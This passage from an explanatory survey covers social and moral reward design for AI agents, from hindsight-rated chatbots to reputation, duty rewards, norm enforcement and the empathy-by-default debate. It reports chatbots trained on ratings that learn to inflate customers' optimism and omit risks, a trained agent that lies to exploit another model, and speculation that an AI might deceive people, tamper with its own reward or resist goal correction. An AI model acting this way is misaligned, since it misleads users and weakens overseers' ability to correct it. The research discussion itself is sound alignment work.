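Liang and colleagues attribute the problem to people rating advice before they know how it will turn out. These raters have to guess the outcome, and the advice itself influences their guess. A chatbot can therefore improve its rating by making the user too optimistic. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows raters a likely outcome before they rate the advice.

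In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers about three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, while the customers had to ask about them. After each conversation, the customer decided what to buy, and a language model simulated what happened next, such as the customer finding out whether a television had 8K resolution. The customer then compared two of these experiences, and the chatbot was trained on the preferred one.

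This simulation need not include anything the chatbot said. The predicted outcomes may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve them by exaggerating, so exaggeration isn't rewarded. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while their real outcomes got worse, until the average outcome was negative. With ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and real outcomes both rose.

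The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots trained in one of the two ways. Each person rated the chatbot twice. Between the ratings, those who had bought something found out whether it met their needs and could then keep or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
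| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, so they gave almost no sign of which one had served people better. However, the chatbots drew on prepared replies, and the participants weren't shopping for themselves. Buyers can also easily check whether a television has 8K resolution, whereas advice about a career or a marriage may take years to prove good or bad, and a simulation of the result could be badly wrong.

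Delaying the rating briefly can even make things worse. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, rated the chatbot again after deciding. The simulation made the harmful choice pleasant in the short term, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. A delayed rating could help there only if it came after the harm appeared.

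### Reputation in a group

A rating is one person's opinion of one piece of work. In a group, members can also build up a reputation from what the others have seen them do. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, modelled this in Cleanup. Their agents' training reward is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α·max(c̄ − cᵢ, 0) − β·max(cᵢ − c̄, 0)

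where cᵢ measures how much agent i has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group's average. At each step, cᵢ shrinks by 3 per cent and rises by 1 if the agent has just cleaned. This is the inequity-aversion formula with work in place of reward. The researchers drew α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and β from between 0.16 and 0.20, so falling behind matters far more than doing too much. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent 2 units below the average loses 5.4 points at that step, more than it would gain from eating five apples. An agent 2 units above it loses only 0.36.

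The researchers compared an identifiable condition, where agents could see how much every member of the group had cleaned, with an anonymous condition, where agents could only take account of cleaning within nine squares. They also had 120 people play in groups of five for money. These players' characters either had different colours, with bars showing how much each had cleaned, or looked alike to the others.

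Groups of agents and groups of people both cleaned more and earned more when members could tell one another apart. In both cases, members shared the work by taking turns at the river rather than each keeping to a separate stretch, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. The researchers hadn't built turn-taking into the reward, so this similarity between agents and people is better evidence for the model than the increase in cleaning, which earlier research on reputation already gave reason to expect. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern, but its team includes most of the same researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

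The match doesn't show that the people had a reward like this one. Players could fine each other, and knowing who was who would also have helped them fine the right person. Some may have cleaned to avoid a fine, or to encourage others to clean in return.

The formula is also only a rough model of approval, because it uses the agents' actual cleaning rather than anyone's opinion of it. It assumes that everyone agrees on what earns a good reputation. An agent that only pretended to clean the river would gain nothing, although a person might improve their reputation that way.

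Even when reputation isn't part of the reward, a selfish agent has a reason to protect it if others cooperate only with agents in good standing. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this incentive alone did not make learning agents cooperate, but that combining it with intrinsic rewards could.

### Imagined approval

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed that the human brain has a built-in approval reward that responds to both real and imagined approval. We feel good when a friend is pleased with us, and we get a weaker version of the same feeling from picturing her reaction. This could explain why people who care what others think of them often behave well even when nobody is watching. Byrnes treats approval reward as separate from sympathy, which responds to how the friend is doing, whatever she thinks of us.

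An ordinary reinforcement learner would behave differently. Suppose someone has learned that returning a lost wallet wins praise, and expects a reward of 1 for it. She then returns 20 wallets with nobody watching, and each time her expectation for unobserved returns moves a tenth of the way towards the reward she gets. If that reward is 0, her expectation falls to about 0.12, and she may stop returning wallets. If picturing her friends' admiration gives her a reward of 0.3, her expectation will never fall below 0.3, so she may continue.

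Byrnes equates this feeling with pride. He suspects that many people think thousands of times a day about how they might look to others, mostly without noticing. Pride could also explain how people carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car gives up small pleasures for months, but from the first day she can enjoy being the sort of person who saves.

The reward is stronger when the approval comes from friends and people we admire. That would explain why a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds, and why rebels often closely follow the norms of another group. Byrnes also suggests that the reward is weak or missing in some people with antisocial personalities.

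Nobody has directly tested this hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes places the reward in a circuit of small groups of cells, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but as far as he knows, scientists haven't identified the cells that would distinguish friends from enemies. Most of his evidence comes from everyday life and has other possible explanations. For example, the woman with the wallets may feel sorry for their owners, or she may not be quite sure that nobody saw her.

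### Giving an AI this kind of reward

Byrnes is interested in approval partly because it might make a powerful AI safer. An AI that wanted only to cure cancer would have a reason to resist any change to its goal, because it would then do less to cure cancer. People are more open to changing their goals. Byrnes thinks this is largely because they want to have whatever goals their friends would admire, and those can change. An AI with a similar reward might accept correction more easily, and if people disliked the way it was helping them, it might stop.

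He thinks that today's language models show some of this because they learned from human writing. He takes no position on whether it would last as they become more capable. He is mainly concerned with future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement, which he expects to lack such a reward unless someone deliberately adds it.

Training on ratings wouldn't be enough. Byrnes argues that if someone rewards a robot whenever they notice it following the rules, the robot will learn to want to be noticed following the rules. The booking chatbot learned something similar, since only its visible conduct affected its rating. In the proposed human version, the agent's own thoughts affect the reward (a later section covers rewards of this kind). An agent that lied about a television could picture how angry the customer would be if she knew, and that thought would count against the lie even while she was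 pleased. Imagined approval would then work like the rating she gives once the television arrives. But this depends on the agent picturing her reaction honestly, and people are good at persuading themselves that nobody would mind.

Byrnes strongly doubts that this kind of reward would work in an AI, though he has no proof that it can't. Nobody has worked out all the details of the human version or how to program it. An AI also wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people who could influence it. Even if it worked, developers might leave it out because of competition.

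A more capable system might also find deception easier. People find it hard to win approval by fraud for long because those around them are usually about as clever as they are and remember their past behavior. If an AI could predict people much better than they could predict it, it would have less reason to earn their approval honestly. An AI that could edit its own software might also change the part that computes the reward.

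An agent rewarded for approval might also choose whose approval to seek. People who face disapproval often make new friends or decide that their critics don't matter, and powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers. Hardly anyone cares what birds think of them, and an AI might come to regard human opinions the same way and seek only the approval of other AI systems. A designer could try to fix in advance whose approval counts, but the system could still manipulate those people. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could not choose their judges, but they still learned which ones they could exploit.

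## Rewards for keeping and enforcing rules

A designer who doesn't want to rely on anyone's opinion of an agent can instead write a standard of conduct into the reward. The reward then depends on the kind of act the agent performs, whereas a welfare weight makes it depend on the result for somebody else. If an agent breaks a promise and its partner happens to gain, a welfare weight increases the agent's reward for that gain, but a reward for keeping promises treats the breach as a loss whatever the result. Utilitarianism judges acts by their results for everyone, while deontological, or duty-based, views hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results.

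Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, turned both views into training rewards for language models that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector gets 4 in their version, and the other payoffs are again 3, 1 and 0. The utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs, which amounts to a welfare weight of 1:

u = rᵢ + rⱼ

The duty-based reward ignores payoffs:

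u = −3 if the agent defects and its partner cooperated in the previous round; otherwise u = 0

The table works out both rewards for a single round.

| This round | Agent's own payoff | Utilitarian reward | Duty reward, partner cooperated last round | Duty reward, partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 4 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
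| Both defect | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating is worth 2 points more than defecting, whatever the partner does. Under the duty reward, cooperating is worth 3 points more if the partner cooperated last round, and the choice makes no difference if the partner defected. The duty not to defect against a cooperator therefore covers any partner who cooperated last round, but not one who defected then and cooperates now to make peace.

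When the duty reward makes no difference, the agent's choice depends on habits left over from earlier training. Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the agent's own payoff plus the duty penalty, which gives the agent a reason to prefer one action in these cases. After the partner has cooperated, the agent gets 3 or 0 for cooperating and 1 or −2 for defecting, depending on the partner's next move, so it should cooperate. After the partner has defected, no penalty applies and defecting earns 1 point more, so an agent that looked only one round ahead would play tit-for-tat.

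If the penalty is added to the agent's own payoff, a large enough gain from breaking the rule can outweigh it. Defecting gains the agent 1 point in this game, so any penalty above 1 deters it in a single round. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, defecting would gain 10 points and a penalty of 3 would no longer deter it. This problem doesn't arise when the agent receives only the duty reward, because it then gains nothing by breaking the rule.

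Both rewards pass the test for social rewards, but the duty reward doesn't depend on the partner's welfare. If the partner somehow gained 10 points from being defected against, the utilitarian reward for defecting would rise from 4 to 14, while the duty reward would still be −3. This makes the duty reward easier to compute, because the agent needs to know only its partner's last move, not how much the partner gained or lost.

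### Fine-tuning language models on moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. To test whether moral training could undo a selfish strategy, they also trained the model first on its own payoffs and then on a moral reward. The model only partly unlearned the selfish strategy.

They then tried the trained models on four other two-player games: the stag hunt, Chicken, a game in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and a game in which the players' total payoff is highest when both defect. Some of the moral strategies carried over. But the utilitarian model kept cooperating in the last game, where cooperating lowered the total payoff it had been trained to raise. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raises the total, so a model that had learned only to cooperate would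 have earned the same reward in training as one that had learned to raise the total.

When a further test swapped the labels for cooperating and defecting, the selfish model appeared moral. It had apparently learned to prefer a label, largely regardless of what the label meant. *MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the training and test games are too alike for the transfer results to show that the model had learned a general moral framework. It also objects that this training is based only on the model's final choice, not the reasoning behind it.

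A language model can also learn moral choices without any reward. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated the best choices for two imaginary players in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first and the other responds. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate those choices. One player is purely selfish. The other follows a model from economics called *homo moralis*, which in its simplest form gives a weight κ to the payoff the player would get if its partner made the same choice:

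u = (1 − κ) × actual payoff + κ × payoff if the partner did the same

With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs, defecting against a cooperator is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ = 4 − 3κ, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector is worth 3κ, compared with 1 for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when κ is above 1/3. This preference fails the test for social rewards because the formula contains only the player's own payoffs, real and imagined. Raising the partner's payoff would not change the player's reward. A player can therefore follow a recognisably moral rule without any concern for its partner.

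The supervised method avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning, but somebody has to work out the right choice for every training example. That is easy in a small game with known payoffs. MoralReason points out that both methods have so far been used only in such games.

### What models do when moral conduct costs them

Developers already train language models to behave well. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) used a set of simulations called MORALSIM to test whether this training makes special moral rewards unnecessary. Language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game, in which players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Each game came with a story that made cooperation the moral choice, while the payoffs still favoured defection.

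None of the models behaved morally throughout. They cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and often did not act in line with an explicit moral context. The models were available in early 2025 and were tested without being trained on the games.

Language models become greedier when they are trained further on only their own payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families this way on three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the researchers renamed the moves A and B so that the models wouldn't recall the famous game. All the models started by earning more than they would from mutual defection, then drifted towards defecting. The models also became greedier in the other two games.

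In Trust-and-Split, the most elaborate of the three, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. Over many rounds, both do best by honestly reporting their hands and giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player 50 per round on average. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

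Models trained on their own payoffs reported their hands honestly, then asked for all the coins. Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' payoffs, which is the utilitarian reward. These models shared almost perfectly with one another but did badly against greedy ones:

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | Own payoffs | 27.5 | 27.5 |
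| Summed payoffs | Summed payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed payoffs | Own payoffs | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoffs | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment is the method Piche and colleagues propose instead. It leaves each agent's reward as its own payoff and changes the learning update. As described earlier, an action's advantage measures how much better things turned out than the agent expected. If Aᵢ is the agent's advantage and Aⱼ its partner's, the update for round t uses

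Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Aⱼ(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · Aᵢ(k)

where the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose sharing has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent and the sum multiplied by βγ is 0.5, the total is −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and sharing becomes more likely. If recent rounds have gone badly and the figure is −0.5, the total is −2.5, and sharing becomes less likely. An agent trained this way learns to help when cooperation has been paying off and to stop when a partner takes advantage of it.

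The researchers then trained a new selfish agent against opponents that no longer learned. When the opponent was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to a low level of reasoning, the new agent learned to exploit the larger model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate because cooperation earned it more.

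The averages make Advantage Alignment look more dependable than it is. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and the agents somewhat exploited partners that always cooperated. The successful runs all used Qwen 2.5. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, training broke down in all three runs. The method also needs the partner's advantages during training, but not afterwards.

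Combining a duty reward with the agent's own payoff might protect the agent in a similar way, since it leaves the agent free to defect against a partner that has just defected. But Tennant and colleagues tested much simpler games than Trust-and-Split. In Trust-and-Split, it isn't obvious which requests should count as defection.

### Learning whom the group punishes

In these two-player games, only the victim can respond to a wrong, but in a larger group, others may punish someone for what they did to another person or to the group as a whole. This is called third-party punishment. The envious agents in Harvest fined others for getting ahead, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead reward an agent for punishing the conduct that its group punishes.

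Agents in their games can zap one another with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another within range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. All agents have access to these records. Each uses them to train a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that the group would punish the agent in it. An agent's training reward is its own reward plus

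- α if it zaps someone and the classifier's estimate is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps someone and the estimate is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't zap anyone

In the main experiments, β is twice α, so the penalty for a zap that goes against the group's practice is larger than the reward for an approved one. The classifier stops learning after 50 million steps, but the agent keeps learning how to act.

The classifier's training gives zaps and missed opportunities to zap equal total weight, although missed opportunities are far more common, so an estimate of 0.5 doesn't mean that the group punishes half the time. Suppose idle agents and workers come within range equally often, and the group zaps 6 per cent of the idle ones and 2 per cent of the workers. The classifier should then give about 0.6 for idle agents and 0.33 for workers, so agents are rewarded for zapping idlers and penalised for zapping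 workers. Without the equal weighting, the estimates would be 0.06 and 0.02, and every zap would bring a penalty. A slight tendency to zap idlers more often than workers is therefore enough to create a rule, and the reward then strengthens that tendency.

The extra reward applies only to enforcement. An agent follows the rules out of ordinary self-interest, because a second zap soon after the first takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the game for 25 steps. The enforcement reward is social, since it can change when others change what they punish, even if the agent's own reward stays the same.

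The researchers tested these agents in two games that require them to work and to agree on what work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if they agree on one. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries, and the other half get double from green. Planting takes time away from eating. An agent's colour shows what it last planted, or turns grey once it has eaten without planting. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind.

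In both games, groups with the enforcement reward earned more than groups without it, even after counting the losses from being zapped. In Allelopathic Harvest, one colour came to cover more than half the field on average. Agents in that game zapped about as often as before, but they were now more likely to zap those that planted something other than the dominant colour. In the cleaning game, agents zapped more often than before, so the gain didn't come from less conflict in either game.

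Vinitsky and colleagues also tested a version of the cleaning game in which each agent learned only from zaps it had seen itself. Groups still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as with public records. In another version, the classifier never stopped learning, and earnings rose sharply and then fell. The researchers are unsure why, but once punishment had eliminated a kind of bad conduct, the classifier may have received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as wrong.

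### How a pointless rule can help

Agents have to learn enforcement before it can do any good, and useful rules may give them too little practice. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied this in a game with 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. Every berry is worth 4 points at first. One hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has trouble working out which one caused the drop.

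Some groups had a taboo against the poisonous berry. An agent that broke it appeared in a different colour to the others, but not to itself. An agent lost 20 points for firing the punishing beam, and its target lost 35. If the target had broken the taboo, the firing agent received those 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Punishment made the mistake easier to learn from, because a rule-breaker lost 35 points soon after eating the berry, whereas the poison would have taken nearly 12 more berries to reduce its score by as much.

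The researchers compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. In the other groups, agents first got better at punishing rule-breakers, then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Agents with two taboos broke the rules more often at first, which gave everyone more practice at punishing. Later they spent less time poisoned and ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with one taboo, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

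The pointless taboo also made enforcement more stable. Some groups with only the useful taboo went back to punishing agents that had broken no rule, but none of the groups with both taboos did. Punishing an innocent agent lowers the group's total by 55 points, compared with 20 for punishing a rule-breaker.

The pointless taboo had a smaller effect on total earnings. Groups with the taboo earned significantly more only in the middle of training. Enforcing a rule against a harmless berry reduces earnings, and once agents can enforce the useful rule well, they have less need for the practice it provides. The advantage tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but it didn't rise steadily with any of them.

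The environment supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them. The agents were selfish learners, and punishing a rule-breaker earned them reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents would learn third-party punishment if punishing reduced their own reward. But it does suggest how a group could follow useful rules that none of its members understands. Köster and colleagues give the example of Latin American cooks who add ash to maize because it is traditional. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, but the cooks generally can't explain why they add it.

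### A community with a harmful norm

An agent that learns rules from its group will also learn bad ones, because its classifier is trained to predict what people punish, whether or not the conduct does harm. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could learn local customs from a shared record of drivers honking at each other. If drivers in one town honked at cyclists just for using the road, a car with the enforcement reward would learn to treat cyclists as rule-breakers and would earn α for honking at them.

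A mild version of this happened in Allelopathic Harvest. Groups sometimes settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. Red and green berries each give half the agents double reward, so if everyone eats the same number of berries, a blue field gives the group a third less reward than a red or green one. Once the group punishes anyone who plants another colour, a single agent has little reason to try to change the rule.

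The taboo experiment has the same weakness. An agent that hasn't discovered which berry is poisonous can't tell the useful taboo from the pointless one. A taboo on the only cure for the poison could presumably spread the same way, and it would give agents just as much practice at punishing.

Rewards with a fixed standard work differently. Suppose four of the agents in Cleanup regularly fine the fifth, even though it cleans as much as any of them. As before, the agent that fires a fine loses 1 point and the target loses 50. The table shows what a newcomer would gain or lose by joining in the fining if the designer counts an undeserved fine as defection.

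| Training reward | Change from joining in |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 |
| Own payoff plus enforcement reward | α − 1 |
| Duty reward alone | −3 |
| Utilitarian reward | −51 |

With α above 1, the newcomer has a reason to persecute the fifth agent, and the two moral rewards give it a reason to refuse. But if the others also fine anyone who refuses, the newcomer loses 50 points by refusing and only 4 by joining in, so the combined reward of own payoff and duty no longer protects the victim. The utilitarian newcomer becomes indifferent, since the group loses 51 points either way. Only the pure duty reward still clearly favours refusing, because it excludes fines. This is an advantage only if the designer has chosen a good rule. If the designer shares the town's view of cyclists, a duty reward would make the car just as firmly hostile to them.

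Vinitsky and colleagues accept that their method could produce harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that in some games it might produce nothing else. They consider this an advantage for social scientists who want to model real societies, which have many such norms, but it is a poor argument for using the method in a car. They also point out that people could sanction machines through the same channel that machines use to sanction each other. If the town's drivers changed their minds about cyclists, their honking would change, and the cars could learn from it. But a classifier that has stopped learning can't adapt, and in the experiments the group kept its gains only if the classifier stopped learning.

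A designer could instead combine learned rules with a few fixed limits, for example by removing the reward for punishing anyone who has harmed nobody. The agent could still learn which side of the road to drive on. But the designer has to say in advance what counts as harm. In the berry game, eating a blue berry and eating a poisonous one look equally harmless for the first hundred steps.

### Keeping only the letter of a rule

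An agent can also obey a rule about acts while defeating its purpose. Tennant and colleagues' duty reward penalizes an agent only for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. If two agents trained only on this reward both defect in one round, they can keep defecting forever without a penalty, each earning 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would earn if both cooperated.

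A rule against lying about one's hand would not have changed how the greedy models played Trust-and-Split, because they told the truth and then asked for all the coins. The designer could add a rule against asking for too much, but the right amount depends on both hands. A longer list of rules would still cover only the tricks the designer had thought of.

Enforcement rewards have similar gaps. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent's colour shows only its most recent work, and the classifier uses a single image. An agent could plant one berry of the approved colour shortly before meeting others and appear to have been planting that colour all along. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on short stretches of video could learn rules that a single image can't capture. Agents are also rewarded for punishing, rather than for the good behaviour that punishment is meant to produce.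 An enforcer earns α only if there is somebody to zap, so it would lose reward if everyone complied.

The usual reply is to reward the result as well. An agent trained on total welfare gains nothing by planting one berry for show, and two utilitarian agents stuck in mutual defection would each gain 2 points by cooperating. Köster and colleagues also compared the groups' total rewards as a check on their experiment, because agents could have kept the taboo by standing still, which would have avoided the poison but left them hungry.

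Rewarding a result doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to pursue it. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model learned something closer to a rule about acts, and kept following that rule when it no longer served the rewarded result. Varying the games and the action labels during training should make this less likely, because a model that relied on a fixed label or move would then lose reward.

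*MoralReason* proposes training the model's reasoning as well as its choice, so that it learns why an act is right under a given moral theory. A model that had learned why to cooperate would have a reason to stop in a game where cooperating leaves everyone worse off. But if the training rewards any argument that sounds utilitarian, the model could learn to write arguments that don't affect its choice. One way to check is to change a payoff that the argument relies on and see whether the choice changes.

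## Whether concern for others can arise from a selfish reward

Most of the caring agents described so far cared because a designer or simulated evolution had made their training reward depend on others. An agent might also come to care without such a reward, as a by-product of learning to predict its own reward. Beren Millidge argues that this can happen in Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). Steven Byrnes, who proposed the imagined-approval reward described earlier, replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that ordinary learning would remove this kind of concern almost as soon as it appeared.

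They agree that people readily imagine what others are going through, and that an agent could do this perfectly without caring at all. They disagree about whether a motive to help arises automatically from the way brains learn.

### How a prediction could spread to others

Millidge is writing mainly about mammals, but his argument applies to any agent that learns in the same way:

1. An agent can't try out every possible situation, so it learns to predict reward from its internal representation of a situation.
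2. It represents similar situations alike, including itself eating and somebody else eating.
3. Similar representations produce similar predictions.
4. The agent therefore predicts some reward when another eats, even though its actual reward depends only on its own meals.

The agent uses this prediction to choose its actions, so if it predicts a reward of 2 from a friend's meal, it should be willing to give up a reward of 1 to provide the meal. Mohamed and colleagues' agents applied their own reward model to others by design, whereas this agent does so by mistake.

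Millidge supports the second step by arguing that an agent representing its own experiences completely separately from other people's would need two versions of every concept, and so at least twice the storage and data. He adds that some brain cells, known as mirror neurons, respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. He would expect this of any brain with a single concept of the action.

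If he is right, empathy should be stronger towards those who resemble us more. He cites studies in which people empathise more with their own group, and with species more closely related to humans. Other studies found that rats wouldn't pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock.

### Why the prediction may not last

Byrnes's objection starts from the same learning process:

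1. What the agent predicts when another eats is a reward for itself.
2. That reward doesn't arrive.
3. Learning lowers a prediction that turns out too high, and the agent's representations of the two situations differ enough for it to lower one prediction without the other.
4. The agent therefore stops predicting reward from others' meals and still predicts it from its own.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for eating, and at first predicts a reward of 2 when it sees someone else eat. After each observation, it corrects the prediction V by a tenth of the error:

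V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

Since r is 0, each observation reduces the prediction by a tenth, from 2 to 1.8, then to 1.62, and to about 0.24 after 20 observations. The person who returned lost wallets unseen would gradually lose her motive in the same way if she cared only about real praise.

Byrnes writes that a child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because the two look alike, but loses this expectation after the first bite. Adults form separate opinions of the two foods, although both are white and eaten with a fork. Byrnes thinks eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are at least as easy to tell apart as tofu and feta, since only eating involves chewing, tasting and feeling full. He accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged.

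### Learning to tell the two apart

The calculation above gave the other's meal a prediction of its own. In Millidge's argument the two situations share part of their representation, so correcting one prediction also disturbs the other. Suppose the agent describes each scene with two features. "Eating" is 1 when anyone eats, and "self" is 1 when the scene is about the agent. Its prediction is

a × eating + b × self

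with a = 2 and b = 8 at the start. It predicts 10 for its own meal, which is correct, and 2 for someone else's.

When another eats, only "eating" is present, so a falls from 2 to 1.8. The agent's own next meal then brings 0.2 more than it predicted, and both weights rise by 0.02. The table shows what happens if the agent goes on seeing another's meal and then having one itself:

| Rounds | Weight on "eating" (prediction for another's meal) | Weight on "self" | Prediction for own meal |
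|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 8.02 | 9.84 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 8.99 | 9.67 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 9.96 | 9.99 |

Sharing the "eating" feature slows the correction, because each of the agent's own meals restores part of that feature's weight. After 20 rounds, the prediction for another's meal is 0.68, compared with 0.24 without sharing. But the prediction still falls towards zero as the agent learns that meals bring reward only when "self" is also present.

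### When the distinction is hard to learn

A defender of Millidge could reply that real agents may find this distinction harder to learn. The example left out the moments when the agent is present but not eating. With those included, no pair of weights can predict 10 for the agent's own meal and 0 for both another's meal and the agent's presence without a meal. If the three kinds of scene are equally common, the squared error is smallest when both weights are 3.33. The agent then keeps predicting 3.33 for another's meal, however often it sees one.

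This reply works only if the learner can't combine its features. If the agent can form a third feature, present only when the agent itself is eating, it can predict every scene correctly with a weight of 10 on that feature and 0 on the others. The agent also has a strong incentive to form this feature, because without it the agent predicts only 6.67 for its own meals.

An agent can distinguish itself from others without duplicating every concept, contrary to what Millidge's argument from economy suggests. If it had 1,000 concepts, complete separation would take 2,000. But if only 50 of them affect reward, the agent could keep the 1,000 shared concepts and add one feature for "self" and 50 that combine "self" with those concepts, for a total of 1,051. Economy is therefore a good reason to expect a shared concept of eating, but a weak reason to expect shared motives. Byrnes accepts that the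 concept is shared, and thinks it may be part of whatever mechanism makes people care about others.

Millidge suggests that larger models might have broader empathy, though he notes that they might also draw finer distinctions. In the example, only the less capable learner keeps its spillover.

### When the error goes uncorrected

An agent may also keep a mistaken prediction because it rarely finds out that it is wrong. At a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 22 observations to reduce a prediction by 90 per cent, which would take 22 years if the agent saw such an event once a year. Learning may also be slower where false alarms do little harm. Byrnes gives the example of tensing one's stomach on seeing a sudden movement. If 2 per cent of such movements come before a punch, being ready for the punch is worth tensing 49 times for nothing, so the brain should update only weakly after each false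 alarm. At a learning rate of 0.001, a prediction of 2 would still be 1.96 after 20 observations.

This could explain why adults still wince when they see somebody hit, but it explains less convincingly why they help. Helping usually means giving something up, so the mistake is no longer nearly harmless to the person making it. Byrnes also estimates that the brain uses about 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to decide when to cringe. An agent that enjoyed seeing others eat would also look for chances to see it, and so would learn sooner that it gains nothing from them.

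A mistaken prediction of something bad can last longer, because the agent avoids the situation that would correct it. Suppose pulling a lever gives a rat food with a reward of 5 and gives another rat a shock. If the first rat predicts −8 for itself from the other's shock, it expects −3 in total and leaves the lever alone, so it never learns that the shock doesn't reduce its own reward. If it predicts only −3, it expects 2 in total, pulls the lever, gets 5 and begins to lose its reluctance.

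Even the stronger prediction lasts only if the rat never tries the lever and doesn't often see other rats shocked for other reasons. Most reinforcement learning agents try unpromising actions now and then, which would correct the error. And avoiding harm in this way gives an agent no reason to look for others who need help.

### When a separate mechanism intervenes

Adults care about one another, so Byrnes thinks something must stop the correction or replace what it removes. He says Millidge's reply to the objection was roughly this, but rather vague. At least two designs would work.

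A mechanism could turn the prediction into real reward. If the brain detected that a prediction of 2 concerned a friend, and then produced a reward of 2 when the friend ate, there would be no prediction error to correct. But the agent's reward would no longer be selfish. It would pass the test for social rewards, because it would change if the friend went hungry while the agent's own meals stayed the same.

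Alternatively, a mechanism could block the error signal whenever the prediction concerned someone else. The reward would stay selfish and the prediction would stay at 2. The mechanism would have to detect which predictions are about others, so anyone who relies on it can't also claim that self and other are too hard for the brain to separate.

Such a mechanism would also make empathy adjustable. The same signal could produce pleasure at a friend's success and, with its sign reversed, pleasure at a rival's failure. Millidge describes a brain-imaging study of Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian-Arab adolescents, whose brains first responded empathically to members of both groups and then suppressed the response to the other group. He takes this as a sign that empathy comes first and that people learn to restrict it. But an evolved mechanism that responded to anyone in pain would produce the same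 sequence. The animal studies have the same weakness, since evolution could have given rats such a mechanism too.

### When another's welfare really does predict reward

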